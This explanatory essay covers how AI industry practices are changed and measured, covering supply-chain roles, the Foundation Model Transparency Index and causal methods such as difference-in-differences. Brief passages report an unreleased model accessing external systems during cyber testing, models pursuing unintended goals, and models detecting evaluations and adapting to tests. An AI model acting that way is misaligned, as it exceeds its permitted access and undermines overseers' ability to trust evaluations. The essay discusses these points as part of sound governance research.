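# Changing how AI is built, deployed and used across the industry, and measuring whether such efforts work

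## What does it mean to change the AI ecosystem rather than a model?

Work on AI safety often focuses on a single model. Researchers filter its training data, train it to refuse dangerous requests, or test it before release. An ecosystem intervention is instead a deliberate attempt to change the practices of many organisations or people. For example, auditors publish findings, campaigners rank companies, legislators write disclosure laws and charities pay for training courses, hoping that many companies will start to build or use AI differently. A practice is what an organisation or person regularly does, which can differ considerably from what they say they do.

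*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and that almost 150 became law. It is much harder to find out how much any of this activity changes what companies do.

### From a training run to a rejected job application

A language model that ends up sorting job applications starts with a developer, the organisation that trains it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The developer gathers text and trains the model on thousands of specialised chips. It can then keep the model on its own servers and let customers send requests to it, or publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download them from a hosting platform such as Hugging Face.

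A software company takes the model and builds a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. An employer buys the tool and makes it the first stage of recruitment. Both are deployers, because a deployer is any organisation that puts a model into a product or process. (Curl and Rozenshtein would instead class the employer as an institutional end user.) The user is the person who uses the result, in this case the recruiter who reads the ranking. The applicants are neither deployers nor users, but the harm falls on them if the ranking is wrong.

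Auditors and regulators examine AI models and tools that others built. METR, a non-profit, tests developers' models for dangerous capabilities, and other auditors check hiring tools for discrimination. Regulators can also impose penalties. Curl and Rozenshtein think several agencies can already act on AI products without a new statute, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the American federal agency for job discrimination.

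One company can hold several of these roles. Google runs a cloud service, owns YouTube, a huge source of data, trains models and sells products built on them, so a rule for developers applies to only one part of its business.

Suppose the tool marks down graduates of women's colleges. *Beyond Safe Models* (Terren, 2025) describes a hiring system that did this because it had inherited the bias of past hiring decisions. The software company could have tested the rankings before it sold the tool, and the employer could have asked recruiters to read a sample of the rejected applications. The legal principle of the least-cost avoider, which assigns responsibility to whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, does not settle much here, because each party lacks information. The software company may never learn whom the employer hired, the employer probably cannot inspect the model, and the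 developer may not even know that anyone is using it to rank CVs.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that developers cannot make a model safe once and for all before release. If they could, ecosystem interventions would matter much less. One of the essay's main examples is the phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening a malicious link or attachment. The text of such an email is ordinary, such as a mention of a deadline and a request to open a file. The file does the damage, and the model that writes the email has no access to it. To rule out phishing, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write any emails, including legitimate marketing emails.

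Whether a use is harmful often depends on its setting, which an adversary can leave out of the request. Any rule inside the model will therefore let through some harmful requests that look innocent and block some innocent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong at the places where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also want anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

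The essay allows exceptions. It makes sense to train models to refuse requests for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, because that material is harmful whatever anyone does with it. The essay is also mainly about misuse, and says its argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. That matters for the hiring tool, where nobody intends any harm and a better model might help. Terren argues that context matters for another reason, which is that deployers differ in what they can manage. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, puts a multinational with in-house lawyers and audit procedures in the same risk class as a small recruitment platform that runs an off-the-shelf tool with little capacity for oversight. Context is also part of a formal safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as an argument that a system is acceptably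 safe to deploy "in a given context".

Some harms, however, have no good defence at a later stage. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) had already set out when it is right to restrict what a model can do or who may use it: when other measures fall short, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can be narrowly targeted. Anderljung and Hazell share the worry that a restriction may reduce legitimate use more than misuse, which they call an unfavourable Misuse-Use Tradeoff, but they weigh this risk case by case. The balance may differ between a system that predicts novel toxins and one that writes emails.

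Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about biological weapons depends partly on facts that change. They argued in early 2024 that instructions for making pathogens are already on the internet and that the hard part is the laboratory work. This argument gets weaker as models become more useful in the laboratory. They also argued that most of what a would-be attacker asks looks like ordinary biology, and that point does not depend on the date.

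Another objection is that testing a model just before release can be too late. Such testing works well for products that mainly endanger the buyer, but a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a post of January 2025, lists risks that arise before any deployer exists: thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, and the model may act on goals its developer never intended, possibly during training. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, a news report of August 2026, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, and that the company tightened its controls and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

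METR's remedies, though, are earlier testing, better security, internal monitoring and more disclosure, which are company practices rather than properties of the weights. People who argue over "model properties" tend to conflate where a safeguard sits with whose habits have to change to put it there. Filtering training data places a safeguard in the model, but getting every developer to do it is an ecosystem intervention.

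In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to the essay that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way do not help. This seems right, but it leaves open how to decide where a given measure belongs. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest, as a rule of thumb, that measures early in the supply chain are better suited to harms anyone can recognise without knowing the circumstances, though such measures are blunt. If the harm depends on circumstances, deployers and platforms are better placed to act, because they see how people use the system. Curl and Rozenshtein add that few harms can be recognised without context, and that deployers may lack the money or the motive to monitor use.

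*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes supplying some of the missing context by basing access to powerful capabilities on who the user is and what setting they work in. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends combining limits on training data, on the weights and on the running system, since each fails in a different way when used alone. Neither proposal would do much to prevent the hiring tool's harm, because its users are legitimate and the harm only appears in the pattern of who gets an interview.

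### Six routes of influence

Someone who wants a whole industry to behave differently has roughly six ways to go about it.

- Reputation: a public audit or ranking names companies, and those that do badly may change so as not to lose customers, staff or political goodwill.
- Mutual promises: companies pledge the same thing together, so that none of them bears the cost alone. Such a voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty of its own. It can still harden into a norm, a practice that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove if they do not.
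- Law: a legislature or regulator requires a practice and attaches a penalty to breaking the rule.
- Defaults and tools: a template, a free test or a pre-set option makes the safer practice the easiest one.
- Persuasion: researchers and campaigners argue for a practice in papers, open letters or private meetings.
- The supply of trained people: courses and fellowships produce staff who can do safety work inside companies, auditors and government agencies.

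The routes often overlap, as safety frameworks show. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities in its models to safeguards it says it will apply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR's own 2023 proposal and counts twelve such policies. California then passed a law, SB 53, under which the state's attorney general can sue developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks. By September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer was calling for mandatory national safety requirements, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). A developer that follows its framework today may be responding to an argument, a promise or a law, and quite possibly to all three.

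### From activity to reduced harm

Anyone who runs an ecosystem intervention has a theory of change, a stated chain of steps by which the effort should lead to its result. Most evidence fits one of four steps: activity, adoption on paper, changed practice and reduced harm. Activity is what the organisers do. Adoption on paper means that a company or person says, in a policy, pledge or contract, that it will do what the organisers ask. Practice has changed once the company or person regularly does it. Harm has fallen when fewer people suffer, or the same people suffer less.

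A non-profit might write a template for reporting AI incidents, with fields for what the system did, whom it affected and what the company did next. American regulators already require similar reports for adverse events involving medical devices and crashes involving autonomous vehicles. Curl and Rozenshtein discuss extending incident reporting to companies that deploy AI, and one of their examples of a reportable failure is a hiring algorithm that systematically excludes qualified candidates.

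The non-profit's activity consists of presenting its template at conferences and sending it to two hundred makers of hiring software. The effort can fail at this stage if the form goes to the marketing department and never reaches the engineers who deal with complaints, or if the form does not fit the work. The hardest part to write is the definition of an incident, which Curl and Rozenshtein call the core difficulty for general-purpose systems. The rejection of one well-qualified applicant is not obviously an incident. Five hundred such rejections might be, but nobody would see them together without looking for them.

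Suppose sixty of the companies write the template into their policies. Some will have removed its substance, for example by counting only outages as incidents. Others will have used it to describe what they already do. A new policy document can easily be based on existing practices. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its safety and security practices align with emerging legal requirements in California and the EU, and described its existing Preparedness Framework as the foundation. This isn't improper, but a reader cannot tell from the new document alone whether anyone at the company works differently because of it.

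Twenty of the sixty fill in the form when something goes wrong. The other forty have a policy but no reports. Perhaps their lawyers advised against keeping written records of faults, or nobody at a small firm had the time. Perhaps the recruiter never complained because she never saw the applicants the tool had put at the bottom. Outsiders can't tell a company that has no incidents from one that doesn't record them. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that an enforcer can fairly easily check whether a developer submitted a model for review. Checking whether internal safety practices match public commitments takes whistleblowers, audits or investigations.

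Five of the twenty repair their tools because of what the reports contain. Applicants are better off only at this point, and they can lose the benefit if the employer replaces the repaired tool with a cheaper one that has the same fault. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, distinguishes hazards, which are possible future harms, from harms people have actually suffered, and warns that reducing hazards one component at a time may not reduce harm. It gives the example of Hurricane Katrina, where the levee failure led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the disaster. Similarly, a fair ranking tool does little for applicants if the interviews that follow are biased.

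The non-profit's annual report could truthfully claim two hundred companies reached, or sixty adopters. Five of them did anything that an applicant would notice.

### Counterfactual, attribution and contribution

The non-profit may not have caused even those five repairs. The same problem arises, in a simpler form, when a resident of a quiet street puts up a sign asking drivers to slow down. Over the next month the average speed falls from 38 to 32 miles an hour, but in the same month the council starts roadworks at one end of the street.

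The counterfactual is what would have happened without the sign. If the roadworks alone would have brought the average down to 34, then two of the six miles an hour are due to the sign. That is an attribution, a claim about how much of an outcome would not have happened without the effort. A contribution claim is the weaker claim that the sign was one of several causes that together slowed the traffic, with no estimate of its share.

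Nobody can observe the 34, so the resident has to estimate it, perhaps from a similar street with roadworks and no sign. Without an estimate, the resident may still have decent grounds for claiming that the sign contributed, for instance if several drivers mention it unprompted.

The non-profit has the same problem as the resident, but with more possible causes to consider. A software company that starts filing incident reports a month after receiving the template may have been persuaded by it, but it may also have been preparing for a new state law or reacting to a competitor's defeat in a lawsuit. If all of these played a part, the non-profit can claim a contribution. To claim the reports as its own result, it needs to estimate what the company would have done without the template.

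## How is a change in practice measured?

The first step in finding out whether an incident-reporting template changed anything is to establish what makers of hiring software did before and after it was introduced. That is fairly easy when the practice is filing a report, because a company either filed one or didn't. Most of what campaigners and regulators want from AI companies is vaguer, such as being transparent or careful, and two people can disagree about whether a company meets that description.

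### Turning a practice into a score

The usual solution is to replace the vague word with many small yes-or-no questions. Researchers at Stanford and other universities do this in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which they published in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The index covers what developers tell the public about their foundation models, which are large general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT.

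The researchers first write 100 questions, which they call indicators. Roughly a third concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another third concern the model itself, including its risks, and the rest concern how people use it and what rules the developer sets. The wording of an indicator affects whether the disclosures it rewards are useful. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that earlier editions gave points for disclosures that were not. A developer could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in the later stages of training.

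The researchers then decide what counts as evidence. They accept only explicit public statements, so a developer has to name the owner of its hardware even if it thinks the answer is obvious. Information that a company gives its customers in confidence does not count. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that some developers claim to be much more open with customers than they can be with the public.

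Two members of the team score each answer separately, giving it one point or none. In 2025 they scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 answers. They settled the other 138 by discussion. The raw percentage overstates their consistency a little, because two people who guess will also agree quite often. At that stage only about 31% of the answers earned a point, so two scorers awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about 57% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here kappa is roughly (0.894 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or 0.75, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is good, but it shows only that the scorers applied the rules consistently, not that the indicators measure anything of interest.

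Next, each company sees its draft scores and can reply. In 2025 companies clarified or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. A company that doesn't reply may therefore score badly partly because nobody corrected the draft.

Finally, the researchers add up the points. Each indicator has the same weight, so a topic with more indicators counts for more. The 2025 edition has twelve on how developers acquire data and five on risks. Developers with similar totals can be open about different topics. OpenAI scored 35 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek 32, but OpenAI earned none of the points for computing power and 60% of those for risks, while DeepSeek earned 44% and 20%. Other rankings rely more on judgement, such as the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts gives companies letter grades.

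### Can the three averages be compared?

AI companies' average transparency score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Between editions, the researchers changed which companies they scored, what they asked and how they collected the answers, so these averages don't by themselves show that companies became more transparent and then less so.

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Who gathered the evidence | Average, all companies | Average, same six companies |
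|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers searched public sources | 37 | 36 |
| 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 54 |
| 2025 | 13 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 7 companies submitted reports; researchers compiled 6 | 41 | 43 |

The six companies in the last column are AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the only ones in all three editions. (Wan and colleagues print two 2025 scores each for Anthropic, 43 and 46, and Meta, 28 and 31. Only the higher pair fits their published average of 40.69.)

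The questions and the standard for earning a point stayed the same from 2023 to 2024, but in 2024 companies reported on themselves and could add facts they had never published. Bommasani and colleagues calculate that these new disclosures added 14.2 points on average. Without them, the 2024 average would have been about 44. The remaining seven points of the increase could come from changes in the list of companies, from documents that companies published between the two editions, or from facts that were already public in 2023 but that the researchers missed. The last of these quite likely played some part. In 2025, the team ran an AI agent alongside its own search for six companies. The agent found relevant information that the humans had missed on 13 indicators per company, while the humans found information that the agent had missed on eight.

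The fall from 58 to 41 is due even more to the change in which companies were scored. The five developers that were in the 2024 edition but not the 2025 one had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from 55 to 49, a drop of six points compared with seventeen for the overall average. Seven of the nine scored lower, while IBM and Writer, a firm that sells AI to businesses, scored higher.

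Even the six points are hard to interpret, because most of the questions changed. Some became stricter and others easier. For example, a developer can now earn a point by saying that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it. The model being assessed can also change. Mistral, the French developer, fell from 55 to 18, partly because its flagship model in 2024 had published weights and its flagship in 2025 did not.

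Scores also vary with who fills in the form. In 2025 the companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54, and those whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. The gap could exist because the researchers cannot find what a company has not published, or because secretive companies don't volunteer. Wan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by looking at six indicators that depend on public material, such as terms of use or open weights. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. The volunteers therefore seem more open in general, but the gap on these six indicators is much smaller than the gap in total scores.

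The best evidence that some companies became more secretive therefore comes from individual answers to questions that stayed the same. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta still said which type of chip it used but no longer said how many. Participation also fell, from 14 developers submitting reports in 2024 to seven in 2025. One developer that declined told the researchers that its team was too busy.

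### Did the index change the companies it scored?

Wan and colleagues think the index influences companies as well as measuring them, and cite the scores of AI21 Labs, Writer and especially IBM as evidence. AI21 Labs rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. IBM and Writer were not in the first edition, but between 2024 and 2025 IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score so far, and Writer from 56 to 72.

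AI21's score rose 50 points to 75 in 2024 and then fell. The researchers assessed the same model, Jurassic-2, in 2023 and 2024, so a change of product cannot explain the rise. Roughly half of AI21's 2024 points came from information it had not published before, and it released its first model card for Jurassic-2, a short document describing the model, during the scoring process. It is hard to believe that AI21 would have published all of this in those months if nobody had asked. By 2025, however, it had a new flagship model and no longer disclosed the computing power, energy use or carbon emissions of its training, all of which it had reported a year earlier. The index seems to have prompted disclosures about Jurassic-2, only some of which AI21 continued for its new model.

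IBM clearly wrote for the index, since almost all its answers copy the format of the examples that the researchers supplied. But all three companies sell mainly to other businesses, and business customers have their own reasons to ask what is in a model. IBM advertises its models as trustworthy, and some developers told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked about transparency. Customer demand can't be the whole explanation, since Amazon also sells its models to businesses and scored 39. Customer demand and the index may also work together, if customers use the published reports to choose a supplier.

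Bommasani and colleagues also compared companies that had been through the 2023 edition with companies new to the index in 2024. The returning companies were ahead by one point. The gap should have been much larger if a poor ranking in 2023 had pushed companies to improve, which suggests that the request for a report had more effect than the earlier ranking. The comparison is rough, because the newcomers could also read the 2023 results and two of the original ten companies, Cohere and Inflection, declined to take part again. Bommasani and colleagues call it "notoriously difficult" to explain why companies change what they disclose.

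Other companies' scores fell. Among the six companies that appear in every edition, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025, although they received the same forms and publicity as IBM. Anyone who credits the index with IBM's rise has to explain why it didn't also raise Meta's score, or argue that Meta's would have fallen further without it, which nobody can observe.

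Another result supports the claim that the index influenced companies, at least in what they disclose. An earlier scoring of the White House pledges found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they protect their model weights from theft. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed this, and Wan and colleagues say some did so because of the index. The two lists of companies differ, so the figures do not show how much changed. It is still reasonable to believe that the index brought specific facts into the open, but there is much less evidence that it made companies more transparent in the long run.

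Wan and colleagues expect the EU AI Act to also raise scores, from the 2026 edition onwards. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties from August 2026, and Wan and colleagues have already matched some of their indicators to the EU's template. If training-data scores do rise, the law will be the more obvious explanation.

### Disclosure and conduct

A transparency score can rise without any change in practice. Between 2023 and 2024, the average score for data labour, the work of labelling and writing training data, rose from 17% to 50%. Much of the rise came from three developers that earned the points by stating that they used no outside data labour. These disclosures were useful, but they did not raise any data worker's pay. Without those three developers, the 2024 average is 36%.

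The opposite error is just as easy to make. Only four of the 13 companies in the 2025 edition evaluated the risks of their flagship model before release and published the results when they released it. The other nine may have run no tests, or run thorough ones and kept quiet because publishing could expose them to lawsuits. A score of zero covers both cases. (A similar ambiguity, null compliance, makes disclosure laws hard to evaluate.)

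To learn which it is, researchers have to talk to people inside companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies that did so, the latest from August 2025. "Responsible AI" here covers work on fairness, privacy, safety and explaining a model's decisions. Researchers used interviews in 106 studies, with 27 participants on average, and surveys in 28. Only two of the 161 included a controlled experiment.

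Interviews can show why a written policy has no effect. More than 120 of the studies report that companies give this work lower priority than building and releasing products. Teams are short of staff and get too little time before a launch, so they check for bias only superficially. A similar number of studies report that even the people responsible for the work lack the training to do it well. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. An outside scorer who saw only that the company had tested for fairness would have given the company credit for doing so. More than 100 studies also describe guidelines and tools as too general to use in daily work.

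Something similar might happen with the hiring tool. A few of the studies look at fields that already have privacy and anti-discrimination laws, including human resources. Companies in those fields often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it.

The review also reports that staff have most success persuading managers to support the work when they can make it less laborious, or appeal to long-term profit and reputation, a specific customer's request or the law. According to several studies, though, arguments from profit tend to produce surface-level compliance. Laws can have an effect before they come into force, because companies hire people and write policies in anticipation. If researchers take their baseline reading a month before a law starts, the reading may already include some of the law's effect, which would lead them to underestimate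 it.

In their review, Deng and colleagues conclude that practice has improved since 2019. In the early studies, many participants had never heard of fairness toolkits, and testing depended on a few enthusiasts. Since 2023, many participants have described regular procedures and dedicated jobs. This is encouraging, but most of the evidence comes from different researchers interviewing different people in different years. Some recent studies recruited specialists in AI fairness, who would naturally describe more fairness testing than ordinary engineers. Participants may also have learned what they are supposed to say. The review has little on generative AI or on developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and only nine of the studies include participants from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which probably helps them understand the work but also means they are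 reviewing an industry that employs them.

A better design is to go back to the same people. One researcher in the review interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they said that their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Deng and colleagues call for more of these longitudinal studies, and for researchers to spend long periods inside companies watching people work. Watching the work would reduce the reliance on what people say about themselves. But a company can refuse to let researchers in, and the ones that agree are probably not typical.

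### Does measurement by the industry's own standards defeat itself?

Some critics think that missing data is not the only problem with measuring AI. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Gasser and co-authors argue that the tests used to oversee AI are part of the system they are supposed to judge. Competition shapes the tests as well as AI development, and developers learn what evaluators look for. The essay builds on a 1975 observation by the economist Charles Goodhart, usually summed up as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Volkswagen, for example, programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it.

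Gasser and co-authors think that AI makes this worse, because a model can adapt to a test without any person deciding to cheat. Test questions leak into training data, as OpenAI disclosed had happened with GPT-4, and some models can now distinguish evaluations from ordinary use. Better tests help for a while, then become less reliable in the same way. The essay calls measurement "inherently unstable" but does not conclude that it is useless. It recommends replacing a single score with several measures that constrain one another, employing evaluators with different incentives, and having every major evaluation framework expire on a set date unless someone shows that it still works. It also recommends that overseers study how a measure failed before they replace it.

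Most of the essay's evidence is about tests of models, but the argument partly applies to measures of companies too. The Foundation Model Transparency Index depends on the cooperation of the companies it scores, and they have influenced its questions. After talking to them, the researchers narrowed several questions, for example by asking for a developer's five largest data sources instead of all of them. In the 2025 edition, the five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all received between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little benefit in a high one.

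Companies adapt much more slowly than models do, though. To answer a new question, a large developer may need approval from lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives, and Bommasani and colleagues found that this was one of the main reasons companies left answers blank. The problem Goodhart described is also worst when the measure stands in for something else. If the aim is to get the carbon emissions of training published, a company that publishes an accurate figure purely to gain a point has still done what the researchers wanted. IBM's copying of the template is a problem only if someone reads its score of 95 as a grade for safety.

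The scores don't look much like the result of gaming either, because most went down, and gaming should have raised them. The number of companies submitting reports also fell by half. Most companies seem to have decided that a good score was not worth the effort, which limits any measure that relies on voluntary reporting.

The essay's remedies can also make it harder to compare one year with the next. In 2025, the index team did roughly what Issues in Science and Technology recommends when it rewrote most of its questions, since some had become too easy or out of date. This left it mostly unable to tell whether companies had changed since the year before. The team could have updated its questions and kept the comparison by also scoring the 2025 companies on the old questions that year. The difference between the two totals would have shown how much of the fall in scores came from harder questions.

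## When can a comparison show that an effort caused the change?

Even if researchers score the same companies on the same questions every year, a rise in the scores doesn't show what caused it. To estimate what would have happened without the effort, they usually need a comparison group of similar companies or people that the effort did not reach. Researchers can use such a group in three main ways, each of which depends on assumptions they can't fully check.

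### Lotteries, trends and composites

In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the effort. The non-profit with the incident-reporting template could have picked one hundred of the two hundred makers of hiring software by lottery and sent the template only to them. Careful companies, and companies facing lawsuits, would probably have ended up in both halves in similar numbers. If many more of the first hundred than of the other hundred then started reporting incidents, the template would be the likely reason. This assumes that the two halves don't affect each other, which would be false if engineers passed the template on to friends at rival firms. It also assumes that the researchers get results for nearly every company in the lottery. If the companies that ignored the template also ignore the follow-up survey, the replies will make the template look more effective than it was.

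Lotteries are often impractical because a legislature can't easily apply a law to a random half of an industry. A common substitute is difference-in-differences, in which researchers measure the group affected by the effort and a comparison group before and after it, then subtract the comparison group's change from the affected group's.

Suppose an auditor tests eight makers of hiring software for discrimination, scores each out of 100 and publishes the names of three. A year later the three named companies have risen from an average of 40 to 60, and the five unnamed ones from 35 to 47. The raw gain is 20 points, but the unnamed companies gained 12 without any publicity, so the estimated effect of naming is

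(60 − 40) − (47 − 35) = 8 points.

The comparison requires parallel trends, which means that without the audit the named companies would have gained the same 12 points as the others. The two groups can start at different levels. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, which is useful evidence but cannot show that they would have continued to do so.

The unnamed companies can also read the audit. Suppose 5 of their 12 points came from fear that the auditor would name them next. Without the audit, both groups would have gained only 7 points. The true effect on the named companies is then 20 − 7 = 13 points, so the estimate of 8 is more than a third too low. The audit also improved the unnamed companies by 5 points, but the calculation counts that gain as one that would have happened anyway.

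The third method, synthetic control, is for cases where the effort reached a single company or country and no other closely resembles it. Researchers build a composite from several others. Say a company scored 30, 34 and 38 in the three years before an audit named it. Over the same years, company A scored 20, 24 and 28, and company B scored 45, 49 and 53. A mix of 60% A and 40% B gives exactly 30, 34 and 38. If A scores 33 and B scores 58 after the audit, the mix scores 43. If the named company scores 55, it has gained 12 points more than its composite.

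This comparison is valid only if a mix of A and B that matched the company before the audit would have kept matching it without the audit, and if the audit did not affect A or B. A match over twenty years would be fairly convincing, but a match over three could easily be luck. Few measures of AI companies have used the same questions for even three years.

### Why eight companies prove so little

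An estimate of 8 points might also be chance, since companies' scores go up and down for many reasons. A permutation test checks this without assuming anything about how scores are distributed. If naming made no difference, any three of the eight companies could equally well have had the label "named". There are (8 × 7 × 6) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 56 ways to choose three companies from eight, and the researchers calculate the estimate for each. The share of these 56 estimates that are at least as large as the real one is the one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if the effort did nothing.

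The real grouping is one of the 56, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/56, or about 0.018. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. To meet that threshold here, the real grouping has to give the largest or second-largest of the 56 estimates, because third place gives a p-value of 3/56, or about 0.054. If the auditor names one company out of six, the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, even if the company's score triples. With one named company, the p-value can reach 0.05 only if there are at least twenty companies in total.

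Asking each company more questions doesn't reduce the lowest p-value the permutation test can produce, because the number of possible groupings stays the same. Other statistical tests can produce lower p-values, but they rely on assumptions about the scores that can't be checked with only eight companies. The permutation test also assumes that the auditor was equally likely to name any three companies, which is false if the auditor deliberately named the three worst.

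A high p-value means that we can't tell from this comparison whether the audit worked or the result was luck, which will often be true when only a few companies matter. It doesn't show that the audit failed.

### Other ways a comparison can mislead

Fear of being next is an example of spillover, an effect of the effort on the comparison companies. Researchers who repeated an audit of face-analysis products faced this problem because companies they hadn't named the first time could also read the results.

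Selection means that the companies in an effort already differed from the rest. The first companies to sign the White House's voluntary AI commitments scored higher on keeping them than companies that signed later, but they may have been ahead before they signed. Difference-in-differences removes a gap that stays constant, but it doesn't help if companies join because they are already improving faster than others.

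Anticipation is another problem, because companies that prepare early for an AI law have already changed by the time researchers measure the baseline. Other events can also bias the estimate if they coincide with the effort and affect one group more than the other. For example, the EU AI Act's penalties coincide with the 2026 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

Strategic adaptation is harder to deal with because it changes what the measure means. Paz (2025) argues in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* that companies reorganise their decision processes to stay below regulatory thresholds, or replace a regulated practice with an equivalent one that the rule doesn't mention. For example, a maker of hiring software could avoid a rule on fully automated decisions by having a recruiter click "approve" on every ranking. The number of fully automated decisions would fall,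 but applicants would get the same results. Paz makes a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Kickstarter's disclosure rule

Kickstarter is a website where creators ask the public to fund projects such as games, films and gadgets. On 29 August 2023 it began requiring creators to declare whether they had used AI to develop, design or promote a project, and it displays the answer on the project's page. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) used difference-in-differences to estimate how the rule affected fundraising.

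They collected 35,832 projects that ended between August 2022 and August 2024. Before the rule, nobody had to disclose whether a project used AI, so they couldn't directly compare projects that did with projects that didn't. Instead, they classed a project as AI-related if its title or description contained any of about 130 keywords, such as "machine learning" or the name of a chatbot. About 15% of projects met this test, and the rest were the comparison group.

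Before the rule, AI-related projects raised about 25% more money than other projects with similar goals, lengths, categories and creators' track records. Afterwards they raised about 25% less. The study's main result is this 39.8% fall relative to the comparison projects. The number of backers fell by 23.9%, and the chance of reaching the funding goal fell by 5.7 percentage points. In the year before the rule, the monthly gap between the two groups showed no significant trend, which supports the assumption of parallel trends.

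It is less clear that disclosure caused the fall. The keywords matched 97% of the 1,220 projects that disclosed AI use, but they also matched many projects that disclosed nothing. If AI-related projects were as common after the rule as in the whole sample, there were about 3,000 of them, and only about four in ten disclosed AI use. The 39.8% fall is therefore an average across projects that disclosed and projects that didn't, although Wang and Liang sometimes describe it as the loss to projects that disclose.

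As a check, the researchers ran a second analysis of the projects that did disclose AI use. They paired each one with a similar project from before the rule, and did the same for a set of projects that disclosed no AI use. In this sample of 4,880 projects, disclosing projects raised 63% less than expected from the comparison. This solves the keyword problem, but the earlier projects only resemble the disclosing ones and may not have used AI. Part of the 63% could therefore come from using AI rather than from disclosing it, for instance if AI-generated artwork put backers off whether or not it was labelled.

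Each project also runs only once, so the study compares different projects before and after the rule. Image generators and chatbots got better and cheaper between 2022 and 2024. If these changes attracted creators with weaker ideas, AI-related projects would have raised less money even without the rule. Wang and Liang adjust for each creator's earlier successes, which only partly corrects for this. Public opinion of AI-made art may also have worsened over the same period.

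Spillover probably exaggerates the effect here, whereas it hid part of the effect in the invented audit. If a backer moves $50 from a project with an AI label to one without, the labeled group loses $50 and the comparison group gains $50. The gap between the groups grows by $100, even though creators as a whole have lost nothing.

Wang and Liang also ran four small randomised trials with 318 people recruited online. Each person read a project description with one of two versions of an AI disclosure and rated their willingness to pledge on a seven-point scale. Disclosing extensive use of AI lowered the average rating from 4.6 to 1.9, mostly because people thought the creator less competent. A detailed explanation raised it from 3.2 to 4.8 and a personal, candid tone from 2.7 to 4.3, while a gushing tone lowered it from 4.6 to 3.2. These results are more trustworthy than the matching patterns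 on Kickstarter, because creators who explain their use of AI clearly probably run better campaigns anyway. The averages leave out 52 people who misjudged the version they had read, which weakens the randomisation a little, but Wang and Liang report similar results with everyone included. Every participant saw some disclosure and none spent any money, so the trials show that wording matters but can't confirm that disclosing AI use loses creators money.

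I find it plausible that disclosure reduced funding, because the fall is large and appears in several versions of the analysis, but I would put little weight on the exact percentage.

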